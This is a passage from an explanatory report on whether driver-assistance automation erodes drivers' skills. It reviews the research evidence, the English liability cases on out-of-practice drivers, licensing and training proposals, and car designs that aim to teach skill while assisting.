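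These are different problems. The first driver may have become worse at judging the space behind a car. The second had forgotten which car they were in, and a sticker on the dashboard might have prevented the mistake. A third participant was used to blind-spot lights and tended to assume that the next lane was empty when no light came on, even in a car without them. That is also misplaced reliance rather than an inability to check a mirror, although someone who stops checking mirrors for years could eventually get worse at it.

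Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios do not report how many of the 60 participants described a loss of skill, and some participants had barely used the assistance in their cars. The researchers also suggest that drivers who rely on adaptive cruise control will eventually lose the skill to keep a safe distance. This could be true, but the interviews did not test it. Participants said they followed other cars more closely with the system on, but that is a choice about risk and does not show that they had lost skill.

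For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla users in 2022. These drivers had used Autopilot for an average of nearly 27 months, far longer than anyone in the road trials. Nineteen of them (18%) made comments that the researchers classified as skill degradation.

That category covers more than its name suggests. One person would be very uncomfortable making a long trip without Autopilot. Another had driven a friend's ordinary car and been too frightened to look away from the road, which doesn't suggest bad driving. A third felt out of control going downhill in a car without regenerative braking, which slows an electric car when the driver eases off the accelerator and is unrelated to Autopilot. These drivers had lost confidence or comfort, and they might have lost skill too, but nobody tested them.

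The sample could bias the results in either direction. The researchers recruited through online Tesla groups, and 91% of participants were men. Enthusiasts may play down the harm Autopilot has done to their driving, or exaggerate how unpleasant they find other cars. Forty-seven of the 103 said Autopilot made them more aware of the traffic, but Nasser's drivers felt the same way and still reacted later to hazards.

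Nordhoff and colleagues report that drivers felt better able to take over from the beta version of Full Self-Driving than from Autopilot, which fits the idea that practice matters. The beta made so many mistakes that drivers had to stay ready. One driver had taken over 43 times in an 11-mile round trip.

Interviews are good for finding out what to test. Without them, researchers studying deskilling might have concentrated on motorways and ignored car parks. But interviews can't show how common or how large the loss is, and they miss anyone who has lost skill without noticing.

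#### Studies that come closer

A few other projects have some of the features that a proper test needs. AutoVision News' *Practice Doesn't Equal Perfect* describes a study by the American motoring association AAA that followed 39 people through their first six months of using adaptive cruise control. That is a useful length of time, but AAA tested what they knew about the system rather than how they drove without it. AAA (2022) reported that some still had dangerous misconceptions, such as believing that the system would react to construction cones in their lane.

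*Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* included a group with no assistance, alongside groups with automated speed control, lane-keeping or both. However, the study lasted only four simulator sessions, which is very little time to lose a skill built up over years.

Another approach is to study people who have stopped driving. *Driver Questionniares*, from the SECAN-Lab research group at the University of Luxembourg, sets out a comparison between experienced drivers and people returning after a long break, to learn which skills fade and how quickly. Returning drivers would show something close to the worst case of skill loss, because even heavy users of automation still do some driving. But people give up driving because of illness, lack of money or nerves, and any of these could also affect how well they drive when they start again.

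In an online study by Meschtscherjakov et al. (2018), the effects of acquiring driving skill were stronger than the effects of losing it. An online study is weak evidence of how people actually drive. But if the result holds on real roads, people still learning to drive are the greatest concern.

### Drivers who learn with assistance

Drivers develop much of what makes them safe after they pass the driving test, so someone whose first car has lane centering may never get the practice that older drivers already have. For *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) interviewed 13 newly qualified British drivers aged 17 to 19 at roughly monthly intervals. All of them said that their control of the car improved with practice in the first two months. Some said that handling the car had at first taken so much attention that they struggled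 to follow the traffic, but that later they could look further ahead and predict what other drivers would do.

This account supports two opposite predictions about assistance. If the car handles speed and steering, a beginner has more attention left for the traffic and might learn to read it sooner. But the beginner may never practise control enough for it to become automatic, and then be overwhelmed when the assistance switches off in heavy rain. Day and colleagues knew of no study that directly examined whether car control becomes automatic while people are learning or continues to develop after the driving test.

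Seven of the 13 also said that changing cars after the test had set them back, because they had to relearn the clutch, gears and steering. Moving from a car that steers itself to one that doesn't could set drivers back further.

Learning to anticipate hazards seems to matter most for safety. According to *HazAPP*, the plan for a trial of a teaching app for parents, more than 45% of novice drivers' crashes result from failing to anticipate and respond to a hazard. Teenagers' crashes fall by 40% after 18 months of driving. Growing up probably explains some of the fall, but Day and colleagues note that crash risk drops steeply in the first months of solo driving at any age.

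Assistance could slow that learning considerably. Suppose a new driver covers 6,000 miles a year, or 9,000 miles in those 18 months. If the car controls speed and steering for 70% of the distance, roughly the share in the Utah trial's motorway driving, the driver gets only 1,800 miles of unaided practice a year and would need five years to reach 9,000. This estimate is too pessimistic if people also learn by supervising the car, since they still see the traffic and can think about what it will do. How much they learn that way is unknown. According to *Learning to Drive Safely*, it is also unknown how much practice people need to develop advanced skills, such as judging other vehicles' speed and intentions.

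No published study appears to have followed people who learned with driver assistance and then tested them without it. There also seems to be no long-term or controlled study of whether reversing cameras and parking sensors make people worse at parking, although this is drivers' most common complaint. Research on young drivers mostly examines whether assistance prevents crashes, and generally finds that it helps. One field experiment assessed 12 novices with and without assistance in conditions similar to a driving test. It can show how assistance affects a particular drive, but not how a year of using it affects a driver's skill.

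### Lost skill and prevented crashes

Driver assistance could erode skill and still make roads safer. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite evidence that automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings reduce the risk of collision.

Automatic emergency braking takes away very little practice, because it acts for only a second or two on rare occasions and the driver does all the ordinary braking. Lane centering can steer for hours, and its safety benefits are less certain. IIHS wrote in 2020 that field tests suggested adaptive cruise control might prevent crashes, but neither field tests nor insurance claims had shown a similar benefit from adding lane centering. A regulator worried about drivers losing skill could therefore restrict lane centering without giving up emergency braking.

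A rough calculation shows how much deskilling it would take to cancel a system's benefit. Let *u* be the share of miles driven with the system on, and *r* the proportion of crashes it prevents on those miles. If crashes are otherwise spread evenly over all miles, the benefit disappears when deskilling increases the crash rate on the remaining miles by:

r × u / (1 − u)

Suppose a group of drivers would have 1,000 crashes a year without the system. They use it for half their miles, and it prevents 20% of the crashes on those miles, which reduces the total to 900. Loss of skill would cancel this benefit if it raised their crash rate by 20% when they drive unaided, adding 100 crashes to the other 500. If they used the system for 80% of their miles, their unaided crash rate would have to rise by 80% to cancel the benefit.

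For heavy users, then, deskilling would have to be severe to outweigh a real benefit, although heavy users also get the least practice. But if a system prevents no crashes, which was still possible for lane centering on the 2020 evidence, any loss of skill makes the roads more dangerous. The calculation also somewhat overstates the case for automation, because people use these systems mainly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile to prevent, and because it ignores crashes during handovers, when a lack of skill may matter most.

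### An experiment that would settle it

A good test would include both experienced drivers and people who have just passed their driving test. Researchers would give everyone the same model of car for two years. They would randomly split the drivers at each experience level into two groups, one that could use lane centering and adaptive cruise control and one that had them locked. Locking these features would be easy to justify if their benefits are still uncertain. Emergency braking would stay on for everyone, because disabling it could get someone killed.

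All participants would take the same tests, with the assistance off, at the start and after 6, 12 and 24 months. The examiners would not know which group each participant was in.

| Unaided test | Skill |
|---|---|
| Keep to a lane on a winding road, then brake for a stationary car | Car control |
| Watch a film that stops just before a hazard develops, and predict what happens next | Hazard anticipation |
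| Merge into busy simulated traffic | Judging speeds and gaps |
| Reverse into a space without a camera or sensors | Parking |

The drivers would have ample warning and a clear view before each test, to limit the effect of inattention. The film test matters because the pilots in Casner's experiment kept their hand-flying skills fairly well but were poor at working out what was happening. A study limited to steering and braking could miss most of the loss of skill. After the final test, the assisted groups would drive manually for a month and then retake it. If they recovered fully, the loss would be closer to rustiness than to lasting deskilling, and much easier to fix.

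The trial would have to be far larger than the existing ones, but not impossibly large. Suppose the aim is to detect a drop of 0.3 standard deviations, which would leave the average assisted driver performing worse than about 62% of unassisted drivers. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, each group needs roughly:

16 / 0.3² ≈ 178 people

If a fifth of the participants drop out, the researchers should recruit about 220 for each group, or 880 in all.

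Crashes are much rarer than bad test results, so a study of crashes would need many more people. If 5% of drivers crash in a year and deskilling raises this to 6%, a trial would need about 8,000 drivers in each group to detect the difference reliably. Only carmakers and insurers can reach that many. A carmaker that sells lane centering as a software upgrade could give it free to a randomly chosen half of 20,000 buyers and count the crashes in both halves. To separate deskilling from the benefits of the system, the carmaker would have to look at crashes during unaided driving. It would probably need even more buyers, because some who were given the upgrade wouldn't use it and some who weren't would buy it.

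Carmakers have little reason to volunteer, since proof that their systems erode skill would help anyone suing them after a failed handover. Regulators may have to require the study or pay for it. A more modest $140,000 project is under way at the University of Massachusetts (UMass) and is due to end in December 2026. It is using a simulator and existing data to study how assistance affects drivers' ability to anticipate hazards.

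Companies that employ safety drivers could get an answer sooner. An article from Bangor University about Uber's robotaxis points out that a supervisor gets less driving practice as the system improves. Someone who supervises a car for 35 hours a week could lose more practice in six months than a private owner does in several years. Their employer could test their driving skill before they start and every few months afterwards, and compare the results with those of colleagues who drive ordinary taxis.

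## Licensing, training and the legal standard for drivers out of practice

Courts can judge out-of-practice drivers before researchers establish whether automation erodes skill. If such a driver takes over badly from an automated system and hurts someone, a judge will compare that person with a competent driver. In English law, the comparison ignores how much practice the driver has had.

### One standard for every driver

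The leading case is *Nettleship v Weston*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1971. Mrs Weston had asked a friend, Mr Nettleship, to teach her to drive. During a lesson she failed to straighten the wheel after a bend, and the car mounted the kerb and hit a lamp post. Nettleship broke his kneecap and sued her (Malcomson, *Nettleship v Weston*).

Weston argued that the court should expect less of a learner, and that Nettleship had accepted the risk by teaching her. The judges rejected both arguments and held that a learner owes an instructor the same standard of care that a qualified driver owes to passengers and other road users. Nettleship's knowledge of the risk did not defeat his claim, because he had never agreed to give up his right to sue. He had checked her insurance before the lessons began.

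An objective standard "eliminates the personal equation", as PolyU's case summary *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)* puts it. A pedestrian's compensation should not depend on whether the driver who hit them was a novice or an expert. One of the judges, Lord Justice Megaw, also preferred certainty to a standard that varied from driver to driver. Lord Denning accepted that Weston was not morally at fault, but thought the loss should fall on her because she was insured.

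In *Cook v Cook*, the High Court of Australia held that a driver known to be unskilled owed a lower standard of care to a passenger who had volunteered to supervise, but it abandoned that exception in 2008. In *Haines v Talbot*, the High Court in London extended the principle that inexperience does not lower the standard to a driver who had made a serious mistake when topping up her car's oil, according to i-law's *Road traffic accidents and contributory negligence* (2026). She was the claimant, so inexperience may not excuse injured drivers either.

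A driver who is out of practice because of automation has a weaker excuse than the learner driver in Nettleship v Weston, whose inexperience was no defence to negligence. The owner of an automated car has a full licence and appears to be a qualified driver. Having hardly steered for three years is therefore no defence either, even if the driver did their best.

The law does, however, consider the situation the driver faced. Suppose a car asks its driver to take over before roadworks. A competent driver needs six seconds to look up, understand the scene and steer around the roadworks, but this driver is out of practice and needs nine.

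| Warning the car gives | What happens | Is the driver negligent? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | The driver copes | No crash |
| 7 seconds | The driver crashes, but a competent driver would have coped | Yes |
| 4 seconds | The driver crashes, and a competent driver would have crashed too | No |

The driver's lack of practice matters only in the middle row, and there the law holds it against them.

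A court would probably find lost practice closer to Weston's inexperience than to the undiagnosed illness in *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998), where a lorry driver was not negligent because he did not know that the illness was impairing his driving. A driver might try to rely on that case because people may not notice their skill fading either, but anyone who rarely steers can guess that they are rusty. A driver who knows they are rusty could even be negligent as soon as they switch on a feature that relies on skills they no longer have.

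### When a manufacturer relies on an unready driver

*Nettleship* settles whether the driver was at fault, but leaves open whether anyone else was. A later court noted in *Hinkson v Holder* (vLex) that Nettleship recovered only half of his damages. He shared the blame for the crash because he and Weston had been sharing control of the car.

A similar argument applies to a manufacturer that shares control with someone it can expect to be unready. The company decides to rely on a human driver and sets how many seconds that driver has to take over. It sells the feature by promising less driving, and its cars can record how little their owners drive. Suppose its records also show 100,000 takeover requests a year, and drivers mishandle 5% of them. The company can then expect 5,000 bad handovers next year, even though it can't predict who will be driving. It could respond with longer warnings or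 a better automatic stop.

The usual argument against holding manufacturers liable for drivers' loss of skill is that drivers choose how much to practise. An owner can switch the system off on the way to work, and the manufacturer can't practise for them. If the manufacturer has to pay for crashes caused by drivers who are out of practice, it will also raise the price for owners who kept their skills.

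This is a good reply when the car has repeatedly prompted its owner to practise and the owner has ignored the prompts. It is weaker when people don't realise their skill has faded, and weaker still for those who learned with automation and never had the skill. Companies also influence whether people practise. In 2013 an Asiana Airlines jet hit a sea wall at San Francisco while its crew were landing without the usual automated guidance, and three people died. PACTS (2023), a British advisory council on transport safety, notes that the airline had encouraged its pilots to use automation instead of flying manually. A carmaker has less control over its customers than an airline has over its pilots, but it still decides what the car does by default.

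The fairest approach is probably to hold the driver to the ordinary standard, so that the victim is compensated, and then make the manufacturer contribute according to what it did to address drivers' foreseeable loss of practice. No court appears to have divided fault this way yet. American juries could do so through comparative fault, and the EU's foreseeable-use rule could support the same argument.

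### How liability changes the incentive to take care

Liability rules also affect how carefully people behave before a crash. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) examines this effect using a game-theoretic model, in which each party pursues its own goals and anticipates what the others will do. The model covers ordinary drivers who share the road with fully driverless cars.

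| Player | What it chooses | What it tries to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmaker | How strict to be with human drivers compared with automated cars | Everyone's crash losses and precaution costs |
| Manufacturer | How good the car's sensors are | Sensor costs plus its share of crash losses |
| Human driver | How carefully to drive | The effort of taking care plus their own share of crash losses |

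The lawmaker moves first, then the manufacturer, then the driver. When a human driver and an automated car collide, the model divides the loss as follows:

driver's share = (k × A) / (k × A + H)

*A* is the level of care built into the automated car, *H* is the driver's level of care, and *k* is the strictness ratio the lawmaker chooses. If *k* is 1, the law is equally strict with the car and the driver, and if it is 2, the law is twice as strict with the driver. A driver who takes more care pays a smaller share.

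These figures are invented, but the shares are calculated from the formula. A driver can be careless (*H* = 1) or careful (*H* = 2), and being careful takes effort worth $200 a year. The automated cars have a care level of 1 with basic sensors and 2 with better sensors.

| | Basic sensors, k = 1 | Better sensors, k = 1 | Better sensors, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total crash loss if the driver is careless | $1,200 | $450 | $450 |
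| Total crash loss if the driver is careful | $600 | $210 | $210 |
| Driver's payment if careless | $600 | $300 | $360 |
| Driver's payment if careful | $200 | $105 | $140 |
| What the driver saves by taking care | $400 | $195 | $220 |

With basic sensors, care saves the driver $400 for $200 worth of effort. With better sensors it saves only $195, so the driver stops taking care, which economists call moral hazard. The roads are still safer than before, because the total loss falls from $600 to $450, but it would have fallen to $210 if the driver had stayed careful.

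Doubling the strictness towards human drivers makes it worthwhile for them to take care again, but it also cuts the manufacturer's share of the $210 loss from $105 to $70, so the manufacturer has less reason to pay for good sensors. The lawmaker has to find a ratio that keeps both of them careful. Di and colleagues concluded that drivers could become less careful if they think the roads have become safer, and that well-chosen liability rules can counteract this.

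The model leaves out Level 2 and Level 3 cars because the researchers thought that including them would require a much better understanding of how people interact with automation. It also assumes that drivers always know whether they are facing an automated car. Most importantly for deskilling, it treats care as something a driver can adjust in each encounter, but drivers have to practice months before they need the skill.

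That delay makes liability a poor way to get drivers to practise. Suppose an owner would spend ten hours a year on manual driving and values that time at $150. Suppose also that the practice halves a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of a handover crash costing $500,000. It then prevents $250 of expected loss a year, which is more than the $150 it costs. But if the insurer pays for the crash and the owner pays only $4,000 in higher premiums, practising saves the owner an expected $2 a year. Fear of injury is a stronger motive, though not for people who think they still drive well.

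The manufacturer, by contrast, is involved in every such crash. Across 100,000 cars, the same practice would prevent 50 crashes and $25 million in losses a year. A company that had to bear 30% of those losses would save $7.5 million a year, which would pay for a lot of prompts and lessons. This incentive is a better argument than fairness for making manufacturers share the loss.

### Testing drivers before they use automation

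Another approach is to require people to show they can handle a takeover before using a Level 3 car. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, studied what such a test might assess. They recruited eight assessors who train driving examiners at CBR, the Dutch licensing authority.

Each assessor sat in the back of a car behind a partition, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. A hidden professional driver drove the car, imitating a Level 3 system in real traffic jams. The assessors spent an average of about 73 minutes in the experiment and described their thoughts aloud. In total, they received 88 takeover requests and also took control 43 times without being asked.

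They hardly behaved like people who had been told that they could look away. They kept checking the mirrors, wanted to know why the car was asking them to take over, and often stepped in because the car was holding up traffic. The researchers used a language model to sort the transcripts into themes, checked its quotations against the recordings, and proposed four things that an examiner should look for:

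- an immediate check of the mirrors, blind spots and road ahead after a takeover request;
- an attempt to work out the reason for the request;
- a voluntary takeover when the system is disrupting other traffic;
- confirmation of whether the car or the human is now driving, and reliable use of the controls.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues would also have candidates prove their manual skills first, much as pilots learn to fly by hand before they use advanced autopilots.

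The assessors are a good source on what an expert would like to see, but a poor guide to ordinary drivers. One of them attributed his constant alertness to his job. The assessors also took over by pressing two buttons, after which the hidden driver steered, so the experiment couldn't show how well anyone handled the car after a takeover.

These criteria also create a legal risk. If examiners fail candidates who don't watch the traffic, courts may come to expect a competent Level 3 driver to watch it, even though the law lets that driver look away. A licensing authority should make clear that it is testing what people do after a takeover request.

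A Dutch driving test lasts about 30 minutes, which is too short to show whether a driver stays ready to take over during a long, dull journey. A test taken at 18 also cannot show whether the driver's skill has faded by 40. The researchers did not settle the question of long-term skill loss, but suggested that drivers might need periodic refreshers.

Retesting every driver every ten years would roughly triple the workload of British examiners, who now conduct about two million tests a year. About 40 million people have a UK driving licence, according to the foreword to Shaw, Large and Burnett's *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* (2020), so this would add four million tests a year. Retesting only the users of Level 3 cars would be feasible while there are so few of them.

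Official action so far has mostly concerned education. *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) found no widely agreed standards for training people to use automation, but listed guidance from several authorities. In 2025 China's police ministry told carmakers to provide training for users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. The association of North American licensing authorities recommends adding automation to driver education, including the risks of misuse and over-reliance. American and British transport officials have also encouraged consumer education. As Wang and colleagues describe it, none of this guidance requires owners to keep practising manual driving.

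### What training can improve

Shaw and colleagues devised a routine called CHAT ("check, assess, takeover") for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity. Drivers check themselves, the mirrors, the blind spot and any hazards. They then assess the car's position and what to do next before taking the controls.

The researchers tested the routine on 24 people in a simulator. One group worked through a narrated slide show that taught CHAT and explained the driver's role at Level 3. The other read text based on the manual for a car already on sale. Everyone then had ten minutes of automated driving and 60 seconds' notice to take over.

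| Measure | CHAT training | Manual only |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mirror checks | 47 | 16.8 |
| Drivers who noticed a car following too closely | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Time from the notice to the first look at the road | 7.3 seconds | 21.3 seconds |
| Further time before putting their other task down | 1.8 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| Time spent preparing to change lanes | 4.3 seconds | 2.3 seconds |

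These are large differences for a slide show, though people who have just learned to check their mirrors could be expected to check them more. The researchers taught no handling skills and found no difference in how well the two groups controlled the car. They had not yet tested whether drivers remember the routine months later.

The long notice also matters, because even the trained drivers took about nine seconds to look up and put their task down, which would use nearly all of a ten-second warning. Drivers would presumably hurry if the request were urgent, but they might then skip the checks.

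Wang and colleagues did include practice. They divided 48 novice drivers into three equal groups. The first received basic instructions, the second also learned about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities, and the third received all of this plus four practice takeovers with feedback. The drivers then did number puzzles in a simulated Level 3 car until it alerted them that they had six or ten seconds to take over before roadworks or fog.

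Both of the fuller programmes cut the average reaction time by just over 0.8 seconds compared with basic instructions. At the road's speed limit of 120 km/h, a car covers about 27 metres in that time. Adding practice didn't make drivers react any faster than knowledge and responsibility training alone. The group that practised kept about 11 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than the group with basic instructions, but not significantly closer than the other trained group.

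Part of the improvement came from drivers spending less time on other tasks, which Level 3 is meant to allow. Before the takeover request, the drivers who had practised spent 23 percentage points less of their time looking at the puzzle screen than the group with basic instructions, and they completed fewer puzzles. Training that makes people look up more often is probably good for safety, but owners who paid for the system so they could work on the motorway may soon stop looking up. In an earlier week-long simulator study that Shaw and colleagues describe, as the days passed, drivers got better at handling the car after a takeover but put less effort into rebuilding their awareness of the road.

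Neither experiment tested a refresher for people who used to drive well but have lost skill through lack of practice. The experiments taught skills such as looking up promptly, which mainly help drivers who have not been following the road while the car drove itself. A driver who has become bad at judging gaps in traffic would need to practice that skill.

The Macquarie University psychologists whose simulator study found slower reactions to hazards doubt that training is the answer. George Nasser told Downes that it is "not realistic" to expect people to take training when they buy a car with new features. He prefers displays that continuously show what the system is doing and where its limits are.

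He is right about classroom courses, which would also miss anyone who borrows, rents or buys a used car. But the CHAT lesson was a self-paced slide show, and a car could play something similar on its screen and keep the feature locked for each driver until that driver had finished it. This would be annoying but feasible.

### Cars that monitor or teach the driver

Design can also help by not relying on a driver who isn't ready. PACTS recommends using cameras, and perhaps heart-rate or breathing sensors, to estimate whether the person could take over. If they are not ready, the car should stop safely on its own. This monitoring works for someone who is asleep or distracted, but it does not detect lost skill.

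A car could help assess its owner's driving skill by recording how much they drive manually and how smoothly. It might then require some manual miles before making automation available again, similar to the recent-experience rules for pilots. But extra manual driving also adds risk. Suppose 1,000 owners each have to drive 600 miles a year that the car would otherwise have driven. If humans crash twice per million miles and the system once, the rule causes 0.6 extra crashes a year. If those owners already drive 4,000 miles a year each unaided, they have about eight crashes a year in those miles, and the practice would have to prevent 7.5% of them to offset the extra crashes. That seems achievable, but nobody knows whether the practice would prevent that many.

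#### Steering guidance for parking

A more appealing idea is driver assistance that improves people's unassisted driving. Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, describes an experiment with 18 young licence holders who drove less than once a month, a reasonable stand-in for drivers out of practice. They reversed into a parking space in a simulator while a motor nudged the steering wheel towards the right path, pushing harder the further the car strayed.

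Six people parked with full-strength guidance, six with half-strength guidance and six with none. After ten guided attempts, the full-strength group parked significantly more accurately than before, even with the guidance off. The half-strength group improved only when the car started from the same fixed position as in the guided attempts, and the group without guidance did not improve significantly. However, the groups were small, everyone used the same parking space, and the final test took place immediately afterwards.

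Wada argues that such a system should adjust the difficulty to the driver, taking over enough of the task to reduce the workload but leaving the part the driver needs to practise.

#### Proximal State Nudging

*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into an algorithm. The algorithm starts from ordinary shared control, which blends the driver's steering with an expert's. For example, if the expert's share is 80% and the driver steers 20 degrees where the expert would steer 10, the car steers 12.

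The algorithm also estimates how much a driver could learn in each situation, by comparing how well they would do with and without help. If help makes little difference, the situation is either too easy or too hard to teach them much. If help makes a big difference, the algorithm guides the driver towards that situation and reduces its own share of the control:

expert's share = usual share × (1 − learnability)

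With a usual share of 80% and a learnability of 0.75, the expert's share falls to 20%. In the same example, the car now steers 18 degrees, and the driver feels most of the effect of their mistake.

The researchers tested this on 60 people in a simulator, half racing and half parallel parking. In each task, ten people practised with the new method, ten with ordinary shared control and ten alone. All 60 then drove unaided.

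In racing, the new method improved lap times about five times as much as ordinary assistance did. People who practised alone improved their lap times even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions while practising, and their smoothness improved less. In parking, the clearest benefit over ordinary assistance was at a starting angle the drivers had not practised, where they improved more than seven times as much. Such ratios can be large even when the gain is small, if the comparison group barely improved.

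Srivastava and colleagues have not tested whether the skill lasts, and two to four practice runs are weak evidence about years of commuting. The method is also difficult to use on a public road, where a learner's mistake can hurt someone, unlike in a simulator.

Liability could discourage manufacturers from building cars that reduce their assistance in order to teach drivers. If a driver hits a cyclist while assistance is reduced, the cyclist's lawyers will argue that the same car with full assistance was a feasible safer design. The manufacturer would have to argue that the teaching prevents more crashes in the long run, and it doesn't have the evidence for that. Parking is a sensible place to start, because speeds are low and it is the skill drivers most often say they have lost. The car could keep its emergency braking on throughout.

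### People who could not drive without automation

Many of these remedies assume that the user once learned to drive and could drive again. Some people have never been able to drive, for example because they are blind, and others will never have learned. Requiring manual driving skill first, as Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose, would exclude both groups from Level 3 cars. This exclusion is reasonable as long as those cars depend on a human, and British law likewise requires a user-in-charge to have a licence.

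Driving licences already depend on the type of car. In Britain, someone who passes the test in an automatic car may not drive a manual one. A similar licence that let people who can't drive use automated cars wouldn't work at Level 3, because they might have to take over at any moment. It would work at Level 4, provided the owner can't switch to manual control.

Florida does not require a licensed human operator for a fully autonomous vehicle. Britain's rules for journeys without a user-in-charge similarly allow everyone in the car to be a passenger. These rules help people who cannot drive much more than any training course would, and they avoid the problem of out-of-practice drivers because nobody in the car has to drive.
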